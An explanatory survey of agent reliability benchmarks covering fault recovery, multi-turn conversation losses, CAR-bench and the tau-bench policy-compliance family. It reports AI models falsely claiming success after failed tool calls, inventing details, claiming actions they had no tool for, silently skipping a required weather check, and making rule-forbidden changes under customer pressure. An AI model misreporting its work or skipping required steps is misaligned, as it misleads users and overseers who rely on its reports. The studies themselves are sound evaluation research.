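The gain from recovery information may be smaller in practice. During the test, the system updated its estimates after each episode using the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded. A real business often wouldn't know whether it had. On a larger set that included the training tasks, the success rate rose from 23.2 to 37.8 per cent with fixed estimates and to 41.6 per cent with updated ones. With fixed estimates, most of the gain came from the list of alternatives and the rules.

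Recovery information also helped much more with visible faults. It raised success from 6.2 to 31.2 per cent after server errors, but lowered it from 33.8 to 29.2 per cent when the tool returned wrong facts. Training then raised success in the wrong-facts case to 39.8 per cent.

The results don't show whether agents know when to stop. Chen and colleagues used stop episodes only in training, because the original benchmarks give no credit for correctly abandoning an impossible task. Their training reward gives no credit for this either, because they feared that rewarding it would teach the model to give up too early.

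Even faults that a retry could fix lower an agent's performance in a long task. In *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent fills gaps in a schedule by looking up options and checking them against a set of limits. The researchers ran one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on course timetables and rejected 10 or 30 per cent of its tool calls at random. Performance fell noticeably at 10 per cent and further at 30, especially for timetables with more gaps and more misleading options. The paper shows these results as a heatmap and gives no overall figure for the drop.

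The model averaged 156 steps per task in the main experiments, so if each step contained one call, a 10 per cent rejection rate would mean about 16 rejected calls per task. At 30 per cent, an agent that retried every rejected call would need about 43 per cent more calls on average. That fits within the 600-step limit, so either the model often failed to retry or the rejections used up its allowance of queries and checks.

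### Admitting that a call failed

An agent that can't complete a task should at least say so. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents do this, separately from whether they can recover. The study gave six models 100 requests, each with the record of a tool call that had already failed, such as an attempt to open a missing attachment. The models only had to write the reply.

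The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The basic version asked for an accurate and helpful answer. Another version also told the model to disclose the problem and not to claim anything it hadn't observed. The most structured version, which they call an evidence contract, required the reply to state the status, evidence, limitation and next action under separate headings.

| Replies from six models | Basic (%) | Told to be open (%) | Evidence contract (%) |
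|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Invented details | 28.3 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Gave useful help | 74.9 | 89.2 | 98.8 |

With the basic instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34.0 per cent of replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0 per cent, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 6.0 per cent. The evidence contract reduced the rate of false claims to 2 per cent or less for every model.

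Many of the requests put pressure on the model, so the 22.8 per cent average does not describe ordinary use. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0 per cent when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure. It was close to zero for requests that were neutral, were urgent or suggested an expected answer. The tool failed in every task, so the study can't show whether the evidence contract makes agents too cautious about valid results.

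Instructions to be honest help only if the agent knows that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never invent a value. With this instruction, false answers fell from about 15 to 6 per cent when agents were denied permission, but went from 38 to 40 per cent when the data was incomplete or degraded.

The baker's agent could follow the same instruction and still order too little flour, because it has no failure to mention. An evidence contract, though, would require its report to include the figure of 40 bags, which the baker could compare with the four on the shelf.

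## Lost in Conversation: the same information, given in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add the details over several messages. By the end, the agent has all the information it needs, but it has already had to reply several times without it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by giving language models the same instruction either all at once or in pieces and comparing the scores. The 2026 conference version won a Best Paper Award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page.

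Unlike in C³-Bench, a single task extends over the whole conversation, and the history contains the model's own earlier replies, including the wrong ones.

### One instruction, five pieces

Laban and colleagues took their instructions from existing benchmarks. One from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify. Cut into pieces, it becomes:

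1. The user wants a 35-minute playlist.
2. It should include Taylor Swift.
3. It should include some Maroon 5 as well.
4. The user prefers Taylor Swift, who gets 20 minutes.
5. The remaining 15 minutes go to Maroon 5.

A model that answers after the second piece has to guess, perhaps by giving Taylor Swift all 35 minutes.

GPT-4o proposed the pieces, and the researchers checked and edited them. In the test, the smaller GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. For example, if the model being tested asks about the playlist's length, the simulated user can answer with the piece about length. Nobody tells the model being tested that more details will follow.

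The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal. Only the model's best answer counts. This favours the version in pieces, because a model can make up to five attempts when it receives five pieces but only one when it receives the whole instruction.

The researchers also tested a joined version, which lists all the pieces in a single message. Models might do worse in the conversation because the rewording lost a detail or made the task harder to understand. The joined version has the same wording, so if models do well on it, neither explanation can account for much of the drop. This comparison does not show which part of the conversation causes the harm, such as the wait for details or the model's own early answers.

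The researchers had already discarded instructions whose joined version scored below 80 per cent of the original's score in trial runs. This made a large gap between those two versions unlikely, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the joined version and the pieces.

### A loss of 39 per cent

The main experiment covered 15 models and about 600 instructions from six kinds of task. With ten runs of each version, this came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models kept 95 per cent of their original score with the joined version but only 61 per cent with the pieces, an average loss of 39 per cent. These are shares of the original score, not percentage points. Averaging the published results for each task gives:

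| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces joined | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Python code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

On function calls, models that did almost equally well with the whole instruction dropped by very different amounts when they received it in pieces. Cohere's Command A fell from 98.5 to 72.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95.4 to 33.3.

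Part of this drop may come from the scoring. The test compares the model's function calls with a reference answer for the entire instruction, without running them. In real use, an assistant that had already queued the Taylor Swift songs would only need to add Maroon 5, but in this test an answer with only the new call would fail. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so the function-calling figures are weaker evidence of confusion than those for maths or database queries, where each new answer replaces the last.

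The drop also depends on whether a new piece changes the whole answer. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time, neither did worse than when given the full text at once. Each pair of sentences was almost a separate task, so the models had little to revise.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse on every run or that its results vary more from run to run. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues repeat each instruction and calculate two measures from the scores S:

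A = P₉₀(S)

U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

P₉₀ is the 90th percentile, the level that only the best tenth of runs exceed, and P₁₀ is the 10th. A is the model's aptitude, or how well it does in its good runs. U is its unreliability, the gap between its good and bad runs. The researchers calculate both for each instruction, then average each across instructions.

Suppose that a model writes the same summary ten times in each condition and receives these invented scores:

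| | Ten scores, in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 95 − 80 = 15 |
| In pieces | 20, 20, 35, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 90 | 59 | 90 | 90 − 20 = 70 |

The average falls by 29 points, although the best runs are nearly as good as before. In the real experiment, aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71 and its unreliability rose from 14 to 47. The more capable models were also more reliable when they received the whole instruction at once, but all the models were about equally unreliable when they received it in pieces.

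Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose reliability, not ability. This is less clear for the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, because each run scores 0 or 100. A model that solves an instruction in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in only two. A model can therefore lose little aptitude even if its chance of success falls a great deal.

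Splitting an instruction across two messages is enough to make the models less reliable. The researchers divided each of 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 with one piece to 45 with two, and stayed between 53 and 65 with more. These instructions were more complex than most in the main experiment, so splitting a simpler request in two might reduce reliability less.

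### Answering first and building on the answer

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to premature answers. They sorted the code and maths conversations by when the model first offered a complete solution. The average score was 30.9 when it did so in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer at the first message, so the researchers could not make the same comparison.

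These figures show a correlation, and models may also tend to answer early on harder problems. But the conversations show how an early answer can lead to a wrong final answer. In one maths problem about the calories in some pastries, Llama 3.1 8B responded to the first message by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept updating its own assumptions as the user supplied the real details, and finally gave the calories for the blueberry muffins alone, although the user had asked for the total.

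Answers also get longer as the conversation continues, because the models add to their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Even when the final code was correct, it averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model received the whole instruction at once. Correct database queries were 14 per cent longer.

Long replies may hurt performance because they contain more assumptions, which the model can later mistake for the user's requirements. In five of the six tasks, a model's shortest replies were associated with better results than its longest ones. The exception was function calling, where scores were lowest with the shortest replies (41.5) and highest with medium-length ones (54.2). This is consistent with some answers containing only the newest call.

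The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies that were 33 per cent longer on average than those of the other models, and their performance dropped by about as much.

Models also gave less weight to the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message. By the eighth message, 20 per cent of citations pointed to the newest documents and 13 per cent to those from the first message, but only 8 per cent to those from each of the second and third messages. This resembles the loss from distant context in C³-Bench.

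### Reminders, hints and lower temperature

An application can repeat the user's earlier messages so that the model doesn't have to piece them together. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the code, database, maths and function-calling tasks. A recap restates everything once, after the last piece, while repetition restates all earlier pieces with every new message.

| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
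|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| With a recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| With repetition throughout | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. It also gave the model an extra attempt and told it that its earlier solutions were wrong, which is information a real application usually wouldn't have. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the joined pieces in a fresh conversation. Its final message contained all the information in both cases, so having to recall facts from earlier messages can't explain the difference, and the earlier exchange itself seems to lower the score.

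Repeating the information throughout the conversation is more practical than repeating it only at the end, because it doesn't require knowing which message will be the last. It recovered 18 per cent of GPT-4o's loss and 31 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's.

GPT-4o's average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2 when its instructions included a hint that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask questions. Its score on code rose from 61.3 to 68.0, but its score on function calling fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

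Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, also had a limited effect when instructions came in pieces. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with whole instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with pieces. Setting the simulated user's temperature to zero as well lowered it to 29.7. Even at zero, models don't always produce exactly the same text, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

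If a conversation goes wrong, Laban and colleagues advise asking the model to summarize all the user's requirements, then pasting that summary into a new conversation. The new conversation doesn't include the failed attempts, which remain in the context with both the recap and the repetition.

### Has the gap narrowed?

When Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent. Provenance Brief's summary of the same article from February, published under the same title (2026), mentions GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, which are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable.

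The improvement may be even smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to the joined version, while the original 39 per cent is relative to the whole instruction. Relative to the joined version, the original models lost about 36 per cent.

Other tests also find a gap in newer models. *TurnWise* (2026) compares each model's replies in a conversation with its replies to single requests, and GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests tool-using agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups in that test are new requests rather than pieces of one instruction. The model that judges the answers also isn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so it may fail to identify where the agent got a fact. The six-point drop therefore can't be attributed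 to conversation alone.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation that models are unreliable. It attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and argues that larger models or better training alone cannot close this gap. It proposes a mediator that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as an explicit instruction. In Wizwand's collection of benchmark results, *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.7 when given whole instructions, 60.8 when given them in pieces and 81.9 with the mediator.

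The mediator's success supports the view that models misread the conversation. A new message can add to an earlier requirement or replace it, and the model has to work out which. But the claim about training looks too strong. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to an instruction given in pieces as they would to the whole instruction. Each model served as its own teacher, seeing the whole instruction as teacher and one piece at a time as student. After training, the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. They may partly have learned to expect more details, so real conversations, in which the first message is sometimes complete, would be a harder test.

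A model also has to recognise when it knows enough to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides 423 conversations and labels each user message by whether the task is answerable yet. In about a fifth of the original set, the user gives all the necessary information early, so a model can't succeed just by always waiting. Eight people checked the conversations and found that some supposedly necessary details only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway, so an answer given before the last piece isn't always premature.

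It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real users. The simulated user always supplies every detail and never changes the request, so Laban and colleagues think the real losses are larger. But the simulated user also rarely objects to a wrong answer. A real listener who wanted Maroon 5 would complain about 35 minutes of Taylor Swift, and the complaint might lead the model to correct its answer.

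### A fact that changes along the way

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related case, in which the agent starts with a wrong fact and later receives a correction. Each task has two versions with the same correct outcome. In one, all the information is final from the start. In the other, one item is out of date, and the agent receives an explicit correction when it first uses that item. Unlike the models in Laban's function-calling task, these agents use tools that change a simulated environment.

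The benchmark has 24 tasks, such as rearranging a disrupted train journey, checking expenses and repairing software. Zhu and colleagues ran 15 models with downloadable weights on both versions, giving 360 pairs of results. In 52 pairs, the agent succeeded with the final information but failed with the correction. In 20 pairs, the reverse happened. Agents therefore succeeded 32 fewer times with the correction, a drop of about nine percentage points.

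Each agent attempted each version only once, so many individual changes may be due to chance. A split of 52 to 20 would be very unlikely if the correction made no difference, although the results are not fully independent because all the models did the same 24 tasks. Three of the models completed none of the tasks even with the final information, so their scores could not fall. The drop among capable models may therefore be larger than the average.

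The benchmark also tests what agents do when they can't tell whether an action has worked. In 12 tasks, the first attempt at an operation that changes something returns an unclear status. The operation has taken effect in only half of these runs. The agent should check the current state before it continues or tries again.

| Result of the operation | Tasks completed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Clear status | 70 |
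| Unclear status, operation took effect | 67 |
| Unclear status, operation did not take effect | 14 |

An agent that assumes success will do well in the second case and badly in the third, and the results here fit that pattern. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear status appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the state nor successfully tried again.

### Missing tools and ambiguous requests

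In Laban's experiment, the missing details always arrive eventually. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) also tests cases where they never do. The agent is a car assistant with 58 tools for functions such as navigation, charging and climate control, and a simulated user plays the driver. The benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 that are impossible because something is missing, and 50 ambiguous ones.

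Suppose the driver wants to change the destination to Paris. In an impossible version of the task, the researchers remove the route-finding tool, one of the arguments it needs, or its result. The agent passes if it admits that it can't make the change. In an ambiguous version, there are several routes and the driver hasn't chosen one. The agent should check whether the car has a stored preference, such as the fastest route, and ask the driver only if it doesn't. Asking when the car already has the answer counts as a failure, because the agent's instructions require it to look there first.

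Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | Ordinary, all three runs | Impossible, all three runs | Ambiguous, at least one run | Ambiguous, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 48 | 68 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 60 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 57 | 70 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 31 | 46 | 22 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly the best at ordinary tasks, but both GPT-5 models were better at reporting when a task was impossible. On ambiguous tasks, the three newer models did about equally well when one successful attempt was enough, but none solved half of the tasks on every attempt. There were only 50 ambiguous tasks, so the four-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is two tasks.

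Kirmayr and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on tasks the models completed inconsistently or never. They attribute about 90 per cent of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks to premature actions. The model either acted on its best guess or asked the driver before checking the information in the car. Asking more questions would therefore fix only some of these failures, because the agent also has to know where to find the missing fact.

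On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done something it had no tool for. GPT-5 was more likely to leave out a required step without mentioning it. For example, the assistant has to check the weather before it opens the sunroof. If the weather check was unavailable, GPT-5 might open the sunroof without telling the driver it had skipped the check.

The simulated driver also makes mistakes. In five runs of each task with GPT-5, the researchers found that these mistakes alone lowered the share of tasks solved every time by six to nine percentage points, depending on the kind of task. Correcting for these mistakes would raise GPT-5's scores somewhat, but most of the gap between solving an ambiguous task once and solving it every time would remain.

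## The tau-bench family: agents bound by written rules

Like the car assistant in CAR-bench, customer-service agents follow instructions that the user never sees, in their case a whole document of company rules. Yao and colleagues at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, designed τ-bench to test agents in this situation. The original 2024 version has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

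In each task, the agent receives the domain rules and a set of tools, most of which read or change the company's database. The simulated customer works from a description of who they are and what they want. The agent can't see this description, so it has to learn the facts through conversation. The benchmark uses end-state scoring.

### A refund that the rules forbid

Suppose that Ines, a silver member, booked an economy ticket three days ago without travel insurance. Her plans have changed, and she wants to cancel and get her money back. The airline's rules allow this in only four cases:

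- she booked less than 24 hours ago
- the airline has cancelled the flight
- she has a business-class ticket
- she has travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons

The agent must first ask for her user ID, her reservation number and her reason. It then looks up the reservation to find the booking time, cabin and insurance. None of the four cases applies, and silver membership makes no difference, so the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged.

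The cancellation tool would accept the call anyway, because it doesn't check whether a customer is entitled to cancel. The rules warn the agent about this. Some of the airline's other tools do enforce rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. If Ines insists and the agent gives in, the database shows a cancelled trip and the agent fails the task.

Read literally, the rules also let any customer get around the refusal by paying to upgrade to business class, where customers can always cancel. It is unclear whether an upgraded ticket counts as business class for this purpose. An agent that suggested the upgrade could justify it from the text, but would fail if the correct final state has no changes.

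### Succeeding every time

A company receives the same kind of request again and again, so an agent that handles it correctly only some of the time is a problem. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If the agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

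where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For each task, the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

For example, if an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 21 per cent, although the success rate is 75 per cent. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 32 per cent, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average because it can count the same successful attempt more than once.

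Programming benchmarks often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. In this example, pass@4 is 100 per cent, because only two attempts failed. The measure suits programming, where a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works, but not customer service, where an agent can't simply retry after wrongly cancelling a customer's reservation.

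How pass^k falls as k grows also shows how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent for every k. An agent with a 50 per cent chance on every task drops to about 6 per cent at k = 4.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, solved 61.2 per cent of shop tasks and 35.2 per cent of airline tasks. Its pass^8 on shop tasks was just under 25 per cent. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been 2 per cent, so it solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

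Yao and colleagues also removed the rules to test how much the agents used them. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that common sense was enough for most of the tasks it solved. At the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent.

Some rules also create tool dependencies. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to find out every item the customer wants to exchange before it calls the exchange tool. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat. GPT-4o exchanged the keyboard first and then could not exchange the thermostat.

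### When the customer has to act

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support at a phone company. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 for a simulated phone. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The conversation goes like this:

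1. The agent asks for John's details and finds his account.
2. It asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he has any signal. John checks and reports that airplane mode is on and there is no signal.
3. The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off. There is still no signal.
4. It asks him to check the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognise.
5. It asks him to take the card out and put it back, and the signal returns.

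The phone had already reported an invalid SIM card in step 2, but John passed on only what the agent had asked about. The SIM fault was therefore hidden from the agent, which could uncover it only by asking another question. The scorer checks whether the phone is connected, so the agent can pass without changing anything in the company's database.

Barres and colleagues created the tasks by combining small faults with known fixes. A program checked that each problem disappeared only after all of its fixes were applied. This produced 2,285 tasks, and they chose 114 for the test.

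In spring 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 74 per cent of shop tasks and 56 per cent of airline tasks, but only 34 per cent of telecom tasks. When the researchers also gave the agent control of the customer's phone, GPT-4.1's telecom score rose by 18 points and o4-mini's rose by 25. Guiding the customer evidently made the tasks harder, although part of the gain may have come from a written summary of the problem and the conditions for success, which the agent also received in this version.

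Giving tools to the simulated customer made its behaviour more reliable. Human annotators found customer mistakes in 16 per cent of telecom conversations, where the customer had tools, compared with 40 per cent in retail and 47 per cent in airline. In those two older domains, 12 to 13 per cent of conversations contained a customer mistake that made success impossible even for a perfect agent.

### An agent that does nothing

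End-state scoring has the same weakness for requests like Ines's as for requests for information. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 per cent of the original airline tasks, more than the 35.2 per cent GPT-4o had scored.

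This problem is much smaller in the shop tasks. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that the agent must avoid a forbidden change in only 7 of 114 shop tasks, compared with 24 of 50 airline tasks. An agent that did nothing could therefore pass only about 6 per cent of shop tasks.

Reporting the two kinds of task separately makes the scores easier to interpret. In Kang and colleagues' airline results, GPT-5.4 solved 64 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 86.5 per cent of tasks involving a forbidden change but 43.3 per cent of those requiring a permitted one.

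### Nobody agrees on what counts as compliance

End-state scoring can also miss a skipped confirmation. Companies usually can't use it because they have no correct final state to compare with, so many ask a language model to read the conversation and judge whether the agent acted correctly.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,160 airline and shop conversations with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents. When the judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. But it agreed with end-state scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations, mainly because it passed 92.3 per cent of those that end-state scoring failed.

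Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations and found that in 11 of them the agent had made a change that the rules forbade. Im compared their labels with the judge's, with end-state scoring and with a simple check that covers only whether a task required a change and whether the agent made one.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on compliance (%) | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
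| Always answers "compliant" | 68.8 | 11 |
| Judge without the rules | 67.2 | 11 |
| Judge with the rules | 67.1 | 11 |
| End-state scoring | 65.3 | 0 |
| Simple check for changes | 59.5 | 0 |

No evaluator agreed with people more often than a rule that always answers "compliant". That rule scores well because most of the conversations were compliant, but it never finds a violation. The two methods that caught every forbidden change had the lowest agreement, so overall agreement is a poor way to choose an evaluator when some violations matter much more than others. Those two methods also need information from the benchmark's answer key, and a company would have to create its own.

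A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped only partly. Without the rules, it passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the rules, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct.

The human labels are uncertain too. The two annotators, one of whom was Im, initially agreed in 65 per cent of cases on whether the agent had complied with the rules. Agreement rose to 74 per cent after they decided to judge only the final outcome and ignore mistakes that the agent had corrected. No evaluator can match both annotators on the remaining 26 per cent of cases.

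Checking one clear rule at a time is easier. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a small model turn stored τ-bench conversations into short factual records, then check them against rules such as a ban on cancelling reservations. With one scoring method, it ranked a conversation that broke a rule above one that didn't about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. These rules concern single actions that appear in the tool log, so checking them doesn't require most of the interpretation that made Im's annotators disagree.

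### Wrong answers or incomplete rules?

Sometimes the answer key itself conflicts with the written rules. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, examined tasks that four leading models consistently failed, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They traced some of these failures to three kinds of gap in the rules:

| Kind of gap | Written rule | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons | The agent cancels insured flights for other reasons too |
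| Missing exception | Customers can exchange an item for a different version of the same product | The agent exchanges a broken chair for an identical one |
| False condition | Customers with a delayed flight can receive compensation if they want to change or cancel | The agent compensates a customer who keeps the flight |

The broken chair is a convincing example, because few shops would want to refuse an identical replacement. The insurance example is weaker, because "health or weather reasons" reads like a complete list, and an agent that refuses to cancel for any other reason is following the rule as written. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark maintainers would normally treat such conflicts as errors in the answer key. They instead treat the key as what the company really wants, to test whether agents can learn what that is.

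The number of follow-up tasks implies that they used seven original airline tasks and three from the shop. If an agent that follows the written rules fails all seven, it can score at most 86 per cent on the airline tasks. Small differences between strong models on the uncorrected test may therefore partly reflect how the models guess at unwritten rules.

The benchmark's maintainers have corrected it more than once. Barres and colleagues reviewed the airline and shop tasks for τ²-bench, looking for unclear instructions and tasks with more than one valid outcome. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026), which Barres dates to 18 March, fixed wrong expected actions, resolved ambiguities and tightened the scoring. Many of these corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and several came from Anthropic.

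In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed the results of an agent whose worked examples included tasks from the test. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* now uses a cleaned set of tasks to measure reliability. Because the benchmark has so many versions, airline scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of tasks.

### Rules spread across 698 documents

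The older domains have become much easier for the best models. Choi and colleagues left telecom out of their study because leading agents already solved about 98 per cent of its tasks.

τ³-Bench therefore adds a bank whose rules and procedures are spread across 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in total. The agent has to search for the rules that apply, and some tools appear only in the documents. To handle a disputed payment, for example, it may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

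At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25 per cent of the banking tasks. When the researchers supplied exactly the documents each task needed, the success rate rose only to 40 per cent. Agents therefore struggle both to find the rules and to apply them.

In a later analysis that covers Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra puts the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37 per cent. The analysis predates GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models, so the best score at the end of 2026 is probably higher.

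### Guiding the whole conversation

A common safeguard checks each change just before the agent makes it. Im tested one such system and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one run, the checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The status appeared at character 950 of the tool's output, but the checker read only the first 800 characters.

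This kind of check also comes too late to guide the earlier conversation. In John's case, it would have nothing to check, because he makes all the changes on his own phone.

Before the agent goes into service, PolicyGuide uses a language model to turn the domain rules into a flowchart of required steps. Each time the customer writes, starting with the first message, a second model, the verifier, compares the conversation with the flowchart. It finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent an instruction for what to do next. If John has turned off airplane mode but still has no signal, for example, the verifier can direct the agent to the SIM card.

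The system also saves the agent's place in the flowchart for each open request, so a customer can raise a second problem before the agent has solved the first. If the agent tries to make an unauthorised change, the system blocks the call and sends new advice. It does this only once per customer message, so the call can still go through if the agent immediately repeats it.

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT-5.4. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in all four runs, and includes PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks changes just before the agent makes them:

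| Domain | No safeguard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Shop | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telecom | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |
| Average | 41.6 | 46.2 | 61.6 |

Telecom accounts for about 70 per cent of PolicyGuide's total gain. This makes sense, because 54 per cent of the telecom rules require steps in a particular order, compared with less than 5 per cent in the other domains. In the airline domain, the simpler PolicyGuard was better at preventing forbidden changes. It succeeded in all four runs of every such task, while PolicyGuide succeeded in all four runs for 91.7 per cent of them. PolicyGuide did better overall because it also helped the agent complete permitted changes.

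The flowchart and the separate verifier each improved the agent's results, and using both improved them most. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent alone had a pass^4 of 25 per cent. Adding the flowchart to the agent's own instructions raised this to 32.5 per cent, and using a verifier with the original rules raised it to 35 per cent. With both the flowchart and the verifier, it reached 67.5 per cent.

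The size of the telecom gain is harder to trust. Without a safeguard, GPT-5.4 solved only 38.4 per cent of telecom tasks on an average attempt, although the older GPT-5 has scored 96.7 per cent on the same domain. Differences in the agent's instructions, its reasoning settings or the version of the tasks could explain the gap. The gain may therefore mostly show that PolicyGuide can improve a weak set-up. It still needs to be tested with an agent that already does well on telecom.

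### Learning what the rules were meant to say

PolicyGuide can't correct a bad rule. If the document allows compensation for a delay only when the customer wants to change or cancel, a flowchart built from it will include the same condition.

PolicyBank is designed to correct such rules before the agent is deployed. A developer runs test conversations and tells the system when the agent hasn't done what the company wanted, with feedback such as "compensation should have been offered". A separate model compares this feedback with the conversation and updates notes on when the agent may use each tool. In the next conversation about a delay, the agent looks up the updated note and offers compensation even if the customer keeps the flight.

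Choi and colleagues wrote three follow-ups to each original task to test whether the agent had learned more than the answer to that task. One is simpler, one has a different customer or product, and one adds distractions. Existing memory systems, which store lessons about completing tasks but treat the written rules as correct, solved almost none of the tasks with a gap in the rules. PolicyBank closed up to 82 per cent of the performance gap between the agent and a human oracle, the study's standard for correctly understood rules. If the agent started at zero and the oracle solved 90 per cent of tasks, closing 82 per cent of the gap would mean solving about 74 per cent.

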